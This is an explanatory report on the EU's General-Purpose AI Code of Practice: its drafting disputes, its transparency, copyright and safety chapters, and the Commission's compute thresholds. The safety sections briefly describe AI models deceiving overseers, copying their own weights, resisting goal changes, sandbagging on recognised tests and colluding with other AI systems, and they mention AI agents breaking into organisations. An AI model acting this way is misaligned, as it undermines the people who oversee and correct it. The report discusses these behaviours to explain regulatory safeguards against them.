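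*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, objected that Recital 110 of the Act lists bias and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk. CDT traced the change to a narrow reading of the Act's definition, under which a model's most advanced capabilities must cause the risk. On this reading, discrimination does not qualify, because a small, old model can reject job applicants for their ethnicity as easily as a new one can. The Act's wording, "specific to the high-impact capabilities", gives this reading some support, but the recital's examples are hard to reconcile with it.

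Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen of their "great concern". The CAIDP, an American policy group that took part in three of the working groups, said the draft requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Under the third draft, a developer had to examine a risk on the second list only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation, asked who would decide what was foreseeable, and expected that developers would.

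The final text partly met these objections. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch group whose president took part in the drafting, explains that developers must now look for systemic risks among broad types of harm, including harm to fundamental rights. A developer therefore has to consider discrimination but can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, a choice it does not have for the four named risks.

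### Outside evaluation

The first draft called for independent experts to assess models with systemic risk throughout their lifecycle, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. Developers said that there were few qualified assessors and that the assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that the rule could turn into a requirement for approval before release, which the Act does not provide for. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release.

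The chairs' compromise in December favoured developers. A developer needed outside assessors for a given risk before release only if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself or could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own staff. Developers would have judged for themselves whether most of these conditions applied.

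The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the March draft was weaker overall than the first, with fewer risks in scope and less protection for whistleblowers. But it welcomed the changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The final text also limited such exemptions. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent evaluators must test the model unless the developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator or shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

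The first exemption makes sense for a small update to an existing model and should be hard to claim for a model with new abilities. The second depends on how many competent evaluators exist and how hard a developer looks for them. Even with these exemptions, outside testing had become the default again, although developers had opposed this after the first draft.

### Copyright

Copyright was the most fiercely disputed topic. The first draft required developers to carry out due diligence before signing a contract to use someone else's dataset, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, had to obey robots.txt, a file that lists which pages on a website crawlers should not visit. Developers also had to avoid pirate sites, such as those on an EU watch list, as the law firm Freshfields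 noted.

In December the chairs expanded this into 11 measures. A developer acquiring a private dataset would ask the seller for assurances about the data's copyright status and check whether they were plausible. If the assurances were inadequate, the developer would examine random samples of the data. Google and Microsoft complained that such measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law", because a company would have to show that it had behaved lawfully before anyone had accused it. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

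The third draft reduced the 11 copyright measures to six. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs of the copyright group explained how each old measure corresponded to a new one and described the result as simpler and clearer. It was, but it also weakened several duties. A developer using a dataset scraped by someone else now had only to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers had obeyed robots.txt. Developers no longer had to publish a summary of their copyright policy, though the chairs encouraged them to. Rights holders could complain that a signatory had broken the Code, but the chairs had dropped the procedure for complaints about unauthorised use of particular works.

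A few changes went the other way. Under the December draft, signatories would make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to protected works. The March draft replaced this with an unconditional commitment not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers, which is narrower but much easier to check.

Authors wanted far more than any of the drafts offered. The European Writers' Council asked for a list of every copyrighted title in the training data. Its honorary president, Nina George, said that without one, authors "can neither file complaints nor check if opt-outs are respected". Open Future, another campaign group, pointed out that the third draft's measure against piracy applied only to web crawling, so it did not cover developers that download pirated books without crawling. The gap mattered because Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a collection of 7.5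 million pirated books.

The final version of the copyright chapter has five measures (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). It no longer includes the measure on datasets collected by others, but the chairs strengthened the duty on outputs. Developers must now use technical safeguards to stop a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training material, whereas the March draft called only for reasonable efforts. This helps authors whose text a chatbot reproduces, but it does not help authors find out whether their work was used for training.

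### Performance indicators

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office should aim for a code with commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". An indicator is a figure or simple fact that an official can check, such as how quickly a company answers a request. The chairs planned from the first draft to include indicators and wrote dozens into the second.

Their quality varied. One was the percentage of the safety commitments for which a developer had written procedures. Its target was 100%, which a developer could reach with bad procedures. Another was better because compliance was easier to judge. It called for independent assessors to receive access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances.

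The chairs had called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments on them. In March they removed all the indicators and, in the general part of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), told participants not to expect any in the final version. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They kept a few of the indicators as ordinary measures, such as the requirement to set out the copyright policy in a single document.

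This was probably harder on the AI Office than on anyone else. An official can check a 30-day deadline in a few minutes, but judging a developer's own report requires one of the Office's few specialists.

### The complaint about access

On 30 April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with participants and on leaked lobby papers. They argue that large technology companies had structural advantages from the start and used them to weaken the Code.

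Fifteen of the roughly thirty companies on the reported list for the developers' workshops were American. Some 350 other organisations could take part only in the working groups and plenaries. There they submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and officials normally took the ten most popular. Participants could speak only if invited and could not write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. The Office had promised to circulate minutes of the developers' workshops, but according to the investigation's sources it did not. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said that organisers told those present to expect only minor changes.

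The Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, had asked for a list of participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked them up afterwards. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

Google, however, told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but thirty organisations that can talk to the chairs directly are in a stronger position than 350 that vote on questions.

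The investigation also examined the consultants who helped the Office run the process: the firms Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award while the drafting was under way. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers. Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all paying members of CEPS. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to participants, reviewed or summarised written comments. This work was sensitive because the chairs had only weeks to absorb hundreds of submissions, though nobody has shown that the consultants distorted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that ties like the consultants' do not automatically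 amount to a conflict of interest, but might be "problematic from a political, democratic or representative point of view".

In June, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions by then, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Its general defence had not changed since the outset: the Code was mainly for developers, everyone could comment on every draft, and the AI Office would keep the workshops transparent. If the minutes never reached the other participants, the workshops were not transparent.

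The chairs responded to feedback mainly by explaining their changes in the drafts. After most commitments in the second draft, they included a note describing what respondents had asked for and what the chairs did about it. They were unusually frank in these notes about when a change met developers' concerns.

### How much did lobbying change?

Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, and some of its interviewees were anonymous, but the Commission's pages confirm its most important point, the separate workshops. It is harder to establish whether access changed the text. The group also overstated at least one change. It reported that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model had become a promise of reasonable efforts, but the third draft still required developers to ban such uses in their terms, except for open-source models. The chairs had softened a separate duty to stop models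 from memorising protected works.

Some of the loosening was justified. The first draft required the safety report for the AI Office to match the documents a company used for its own decisions. Respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into dangerous capabilities before staff could begin it. The chairs were right to drop the rule, whoever suggested it. Their reason for dropping the indicators is less clear. In December they still expected the final Code to contain more detailed indicators, but in March they removed them all. Many were poor, which may be reason enough, and the investigation produced no lobby paper that asked for their removal.

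Lobbying probably affected how the Code treated discrimination. Google and Microsoft requested a specific change, and the next draft contained it. Their identical wording is good evidence that the two companies worked from a common text, but it doesn't show why the chairs agreed to the change. The chairs had already split the risks into two lists before the companies criticised the second draft in their papers, and the narrow reading of the Act gave the chairs a legal reason to go further. Several chairs also came from a field most concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which all stayed on the main list.

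The companies' influence is clearest on copyright. They attacked the provisions on dataset due diligence in the first two drafts, and the chairs cut these back in the third draft and dropped them from the final text. Rights holders pushed just as hard for stricter rules but won little on training data.

Developers' strongest leverage was that they could refuse to sign, because the Act made the Code voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would stay out unless the second draft changed significantly, and Google also expressed doubts. The chairs knew that a strict code without signatures would achieve little. A representative of one civil society group said that without signatures the whole exercise would be "a joke". Virkkunen added to the pressure in February 2025 by promising that the Code would bring no "extra burden". Companies would have had this leverage even without the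 private workshops.

Academic work supports this broader view. According to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*, Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón compared the Act, the Code and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines in a peer-reviewed study and found that large technology companies had a growing role in carrying out the rules meant to govern them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, also finds that industry did much to shape the Code and that the Code leaves developers considerable discretion over how they comply.

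The companies did not get everything they asked for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter sets a minimum standard "that goes far beyond current industry practices". The drafters also restored outside evaluation after developers had argued against it.

The last round is the hardest to judge because the chairs published nothing between the March draft and the final text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who persuaded them to drop the measure on datasets, or when. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end.

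## What the Code of Practice asks developers to do

The final Code has three chapters, each containing broad commitments and more detailed measures. The Transparency and Copyright chapters cover duties that Article 53 of the Act places on every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter covers duties under Article 55 and concerns only "the small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. While drafting, the Code's chairs assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have the Article 55 duties.

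### Transparency

The *Transparency Chapter* combines the two documentation duties in Article 53. It requires signatories to have documented every item on a standard Model Documentation Form by the time they place a model on the market. They can fill in the form or keep the same information in another format. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, hosts the text cited here and the code's other two chapters.

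The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies that build products on the model. It requires developers to give downstream companies the items marked for them without waiting for a request. If a downstream company needs more information to understand the model's limits or meet its own legal duties, the developer must provide it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

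The AI Office receives this information only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's task at that moment. National authorities must request it through the Office, for example when they are checking a hiring tool built on another company's model. The Office may therefore know little about a model below the systemic-risk tier until it has a reason to ask.

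Developers must keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The chapter encourages them to consider publishing some of it but does not require this. Open-source models have the same exemption as in the Act.

### Copyright

The Copyright chapter requires signatories to set out their copyright policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it. Its other four measures cover lawful access to content, opt-outs, infringing outputs and complaints.

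A signatory's crawlers must not bypass paywalls or similar technical barriers. They must also skip websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Both rules also cover crawlers that other companies run on the signatory's behalf. For data that third parties scraped independently, the chapter only notes that copyright law still applies.

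Crawlers must obey robots.txt, which helps whoever controls a website but not a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site. The chapter therefore also requires signatories to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as a notice in an image's metadata. But a method counts only if a standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The Commission consulted on a list of agreed methods until 9 January 2026 and planned to review the list at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. It was still trying to broker an agreement when it wrote its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Until the parties agree, a developer can argue that many alternatives to robots.txt do not bind it.

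Signatories must publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, and let rights holders subscribe to updates. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reported that the AI Office discussed this duty with signatories in July 2026. Publishers may also fear that blocking AI training will push their pages down in search results, but the chapter only encourages companies with search engines to avoid this.

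Signatories must use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop a model's outputs from unlawfully reproducing protected training material. They must also ban infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the final text has no measure against memorisation in the model itself. A model may therefore retain the text of a novel in its parameters as long as safeguards prevent the model from outputting it.

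Rights holders can complain electronically when a signatory breaks these commitments, and the signatory must respond within a "reasonable time", though the chapter does not specify a number of days. Following the chapter does not amount to compliance with copyright law, and courts still decide whether a signatory has complied.

The Commission issued a separate template for the public summary of training content in July 2025. Developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. Smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

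### Safety and security: from four duties to ten commitments

The Safety and Security chapter expands the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments. The table pairs the wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* with the steps a developer has to take.

| Article 55 | Steps in the Code |
|---|---|
| "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" | Test the model for each risk, normally with outside evaluators |
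| "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | Adopt a framework, identify and analyse risks, set limits, decide whether to proceed, apply safeguards, monitor after release |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Set a security goal and meet it |

To carry out the four duties, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, publish summaries and follow rules on responsibility inside the company. The chapter added these measures, which Article 55 does not mention.

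### Adopting a framework

A signatory training its most capable model yet needs a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that explains how the company will manage systemic risks. Many developers already had voluntary policies of this kind, but the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* prescribes what the Framework must contain.

The framework describes how the company will test for risks, how much risk it will accept and which protections it will add as its models become more capable. It must also include the company's forecast of when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. During training, the company runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation. Worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment.

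The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, which should give the Office about a week to read it before release. The company must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or a change in its models casts doubt on it.

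The framework also states who is responsible for risk. Under the chapter, a developer can have a board committee oversee the work and an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitor it. Staff need enough money, computing power and information to do their jobs. The chapter mentions protection from retaliation for employees who report risks to the authorities only as an example of a "healthy risk culture". The chairs thought existing legal protection had limitations and, in a statement published with the chapter, recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

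### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks for a model in the systemic-risk tier:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.* The model could make it much easier to acquire or use such weapons, increase the damage they do, or contribute to an accident.
- *Loss of control.* People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
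- *Cyber offence.* The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation.* The model could help to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Henry Papadatos noted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that no company's framework at the time covered all four risks comprehensively. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control.

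Developers start their search for other risks from the types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chapter lists examples to consider, among them harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual abuse material. Developers must also take into account research, past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel. The Office can therefore raise a risk that a developer must consider, but it does not decide the outcome.

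A candidate risk counts as systemic only if it meets the rest of that definition, including that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Developers also look at how fast the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it.

A company might worry, for instance, that its model will deepen some users' delusions. It must consider this risk because public mental health is on the list. But, as with discrimination, it could do nothing further about the risk under this chapter if it concluded that much weaker models have the same effect. It would have to describe to the AI Office how it identifies risks.

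Politicians who had negotiated the Act objected to the looser March draft in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025). They wrote that voluntary assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "never the intention" of the final negotiations. The July text addressed only part of their objection.

The chapter also gives developers a long list of possible sources of risk, covering what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what it has access to. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that some of these sources, such as learning new tasks and colluding with other AI systems, closely match the problems posed by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Article 55 refers only to the "sources" of systemic risks, without naming any.

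For each risk it identifies, the developer then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

### Testing the model

Developers begin their analysis with information from outside the model, such as scientific literature, incident records and expert interviews. They use it to design tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The tests must be at least "state of the art", which the chapter defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept. A company therefore can't defend a test simply by showing that its competitors use it.

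The chapter also sets conditions, not mentioned in Article 55, to prevent tests from making a model look safer than it is. Evaluators must draw out the model's abilities, for example by giving it tools or training it further, at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised a test. They need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. According to the chapter, twenty business days is enough for most tests.

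The developer uses the results and the scenarios to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. Papadatos considered this a major advance, since companies usually measured only a model's capabilities and compared them with a threshold. But the estimate can be a percentage, a range of damage in euros or a single word such as "moderate", which an official would find hard to disprove.

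#### When outsiders must test it

For each systemic risk, both the developer's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the developer and free from its control in reaching their conclusions. They need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and procedures for keeping information secure. The developer must give them the access, time and resources they need, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

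A developer can go without outside evaluators in two situations, one of which is that it looked early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exception to the AI Office.

The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been through the full process, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know it well enough to compare the two, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it:

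- raises no materially different scenario for the risk in question;
- scores no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk; and
- has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gave the example of a company that trains three versions of Anthropic's Claude at once: Opus, the largest, and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar protections to the other two, it does not have to repeat all the work for them. The Code treats older models more generously, because a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's process.

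### Setting limits and deciding whether to proceed

Article 55 does not specify how much remaining risk is too much, but the Code sets out a procedure for deciding. A developer defines risk tiers for each risk and explains how it will use them to decide what is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, developers may use other criteria, unless it is one of the four risks that every developer must assess.

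For cyber offence, a developer might define one tier as models that can help a beginner exploit known software flaws, and the next as models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. It could decide to release a model in the lower tier with ordinary safeguards, and one in the higher tier only to vetted customers. Another developer could define the tiers differently. The chapter gives no example tiers and sets no maximum probability of harm.

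The developer must leave a safety margin, whatever limit it chooses. The margin has to allow for tests that missed an ability, improvements after the assessment and users who get around the safeguards. The chapter doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add protections, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict, delay, withdraw or recall the model. This is the strictest rule in the chapter. It commits signatories not to release a model whose risks are too high by their own standards, something Article 55 does not expressly ban.

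The rule mentions development and use, which suggests that it can apply before a model is released. Papadatos nonetheless argued that there is a crucial gap for models that a company trains and uses only internally, because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. Whether such models are covered became an urgent question after the break-ins of 2026.

### Safeguards and security

The safeguards must be appropriate to the risk and able to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The chapter lists several options, including filtering dangerous material out of the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and giving access to a few vetted users first. None of these is compulsory, but the developer must give the AI Office a description of the safeguards it uses and their limitations.

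The chapter is more specific about security. Each signatory adopts a Security Goal naming the attackers it intends to keep out, which include at least insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The chapter describes the outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

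That description gives "adequate" in Article 55 a meaning that an expert can test. The protection it requires is modest for something as valuable as a frontier model, since a major intelligence service can spend far more than €1 million. The developer must protect against state attackers only if it counts them among its "other expected threat actors", taking into account how capable its models are.

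The Code counts AI models as insiders, along with employees. Signatories must reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the company, normally by running it in isolated environments. They must also keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, run background checks on staff with access, and hire or train people to attack their defences. Signatories can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective.

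The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Guarding weights does little good when attackers can get better ones for free. As open models improve, more closed models will become exempt, even if stealing them would still harm their owners.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. It also contains the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports by outside evaluators, a description of the safeguards, and an outline of the model's planned development over the next six months.

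The Office gets all of this without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It can ask for more samples and for further records, which the developer must keep for at least ten years after release. This gives officials much more than the text of Article 55 guarantees them.

But developers do not have to wait for the Office to approve the report before they release a model. They can send it on the day of release, so although the Office learns of a bad decision early, it may not have time to study the report and prevent the release before the public starts using the model. A developer acting in good faith can even deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately sends a shorter one with its reasons for going ahead.

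Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their reasoning, such as an incident or a new ability. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or they will release a more capable one within a month.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove commercially sensitive details, and they don't need to publish summaries for similarly safe models. Papadatos described the provision as a requirement to publish and expected it to allow public scrutiny. CSET argued that such limited disclosure "significantly reduces" outside scrutiny of what developers do.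 CSET's reading is closer to the text, because a developer can decide that a summary is unnecessary.

Smaller firms may give less detail in their model reports and assign oversight to one board member instead of a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help finding evaluators and monitoring their models. But they have no general exemption from testing, security or incident reporting. These rules affect few small firms, because most cannot afford to train a model above the threshold.

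### Monitoring after release

Once customers are using the model, the developer has to look for signs that its assessment was wrong. It might collect user complaints, pay people who find flaws or analyse usage while protecting privacy. If it also sells a product containing the model, such as a chatbot, it must monitor the model in that product. At the July 2026 meeting with signatories, the AI Office presented ways to supplement pre-release tests with data on real use.

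The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, unless the model counts as similarly safe. This access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and any available chains of thought, the intermediate text a model produces while working on an answer. Researchers otherwise rarely see either for a closed model.

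If the evaluators follow rules on security, user data and disclosure, the developer may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators, but the developer sets the criteria for selecting them. It must publish those criteria, but the chapter does not define an "adequate number" of evaluators.

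### Reporting serious incidents

The biggest gain in precision over Article 55 is in incident reporting, where the Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
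| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. They can be extended only in exceptional circumstances.

The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, how the model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. A full analysis of the causes can come later. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its records for at least five years. Reporting does not count as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies not to report.

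The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list as a separate type of harm. Under that definition, a theft of model weights might not qualify unless it also caused, for example, serious damage to property. The Code's deadline became relevant in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations.

Near misses, in which serious harm could have occurred but did not, have no deadline of their own, but they can oblige a developer to review its framework or update its model report. The developer initially decides whether an event was a near miss or an incident, though it has an obvious interest in the answer.

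### Who decides how much risk is too much?

The most disputed part of the chapter is that it lets developers set their own limits. Papadatos defended the Code overall but wanted future regulation to move towards explicit limits, as in other dangerous industries. He noted that the US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. A regulator can set such a figure because engineers have decades of data on aircraft failures. Nobody has similar data on AI-assisted pandemics, and Papadatos accepted that common limits would be hard to define for every risk.

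interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by a European think tank, describes the underlying problem as a choice between rules so specific that they soon become obsolete and rules so vague that companies do not know what to do. The Act leaned towards the second, and Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that it built uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it. The Code has reduced that uncertainty for procedures and deadlines, but not for the level of risk that society has to bear.

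CSET argues in defence that developers must at least set their risk limits in advance. Reviews of company practice in 2025 had found that almost no company had defined acceptable risk, so a company could wait until a product was ready to sell before deciding how much risk to tolerate. A written limit makes that harder and gives the AI Office a standard to hold the developer to.

The advance commitment is weaker than CSET suggests, because a developer can revise its framework, including its tiers, if it records the reasons and sends the new version to the Office within five business days. The developer must keep the framework state of the art, but this standard applies more to methods of assessment than to how many deaths a company may risk.

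The Commission does not have to accept a lax threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Code also requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Officials could therefore argue that a company with a very high threshold has not mitigated its risks as Article 55 requires. They would need the expertise to prove this, and they would have no official number to cite.

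The chairs called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and hoped it would become a starting point for global standards. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) agreed that it could play a vital role in governing advanced AI beyond Europe. CSET gave a reason to expect this: developers are unlikely to train separate models for different markets just to avoid EU rules. If so, a weak limit chosen by one company would also apply outside Europe.

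The chairs also wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The Commission has since described the Code as a flexible instrument that it intends to update. Future updates could add common limits if testing methods mature.

Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer change its safety approach because a rival has released a capable but potentially unsafe model. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little danger when one is already available. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The chapter does not mention these clauses, but according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they should use them only in exceptional circumstances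 and with appropriate safeguards.

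## The Commission's guidelines on which models are covered

The Code of Practice sets out how a developer can meet its duties but does not specify which developers have them. Because the Act gives no measure of "significant generality", a start-up with a small language model could not tell whether it needed a copyright policy. A bank that had fine-tuned another company's model was also unsure whether it had become a provider.

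The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the obligations began to apply. It had consulted the public for a month that spring and taken advice from experts assembled by its in-house science service. On 24 July it published the template for the public summary of training data, which left developers nine days to study it.

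The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission is the sole enforcer of these duties and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so ignoring them is risky for most companies.

### The 10^23 test

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. Language qualifies because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but they can still serve many purposes.

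Recital 98 of the Act had suggested a billion parameters and a large amount of data. Compute combines the two in one number, which developers can estimate with the formula from the first section of this report, 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens falls just below the line:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens is well above it:

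6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The two models are nearly the same size, and the difference comes almost entirely from the amount of training data. The smaller one would reach the threshold if it were trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

A Commission spokesperson called the test fairly straightforward, The Stack reported, but it is only indicative. An unusually capable model can count as general-purpose even if it is below the threshold. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and models that play chess or forecast the weather normally fall outside the rules however much compute they use.

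The consultation draft set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because the examples below that level came from universities and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of the developers the Act should cover.

### Counting the compute

For the 10^23 test, a developer counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, above which the Act presumes systemic risk, it counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If the developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It must also include the compute behind any existing weights that it merges into the model or uses as a starting point.

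Training compute does not include compute spent on safety tests or on failed experiments that produced only knowledge for the researchers. The developer can also leave out compute used to train auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training, and compute used to train a larger model that was then used to train the new one.

Developers who do not want to use the formula can work from their hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. For one image generator, the European Commission started from 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and assumed 50% utilisation:

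200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10^25 and should be in the upper tier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to a more basic weakness in the EU and other jurisdictions, which rely on developers' own figures.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

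Many European companies adapt existing models and never train one from scratch. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test does not apply to the original developer's own updates.

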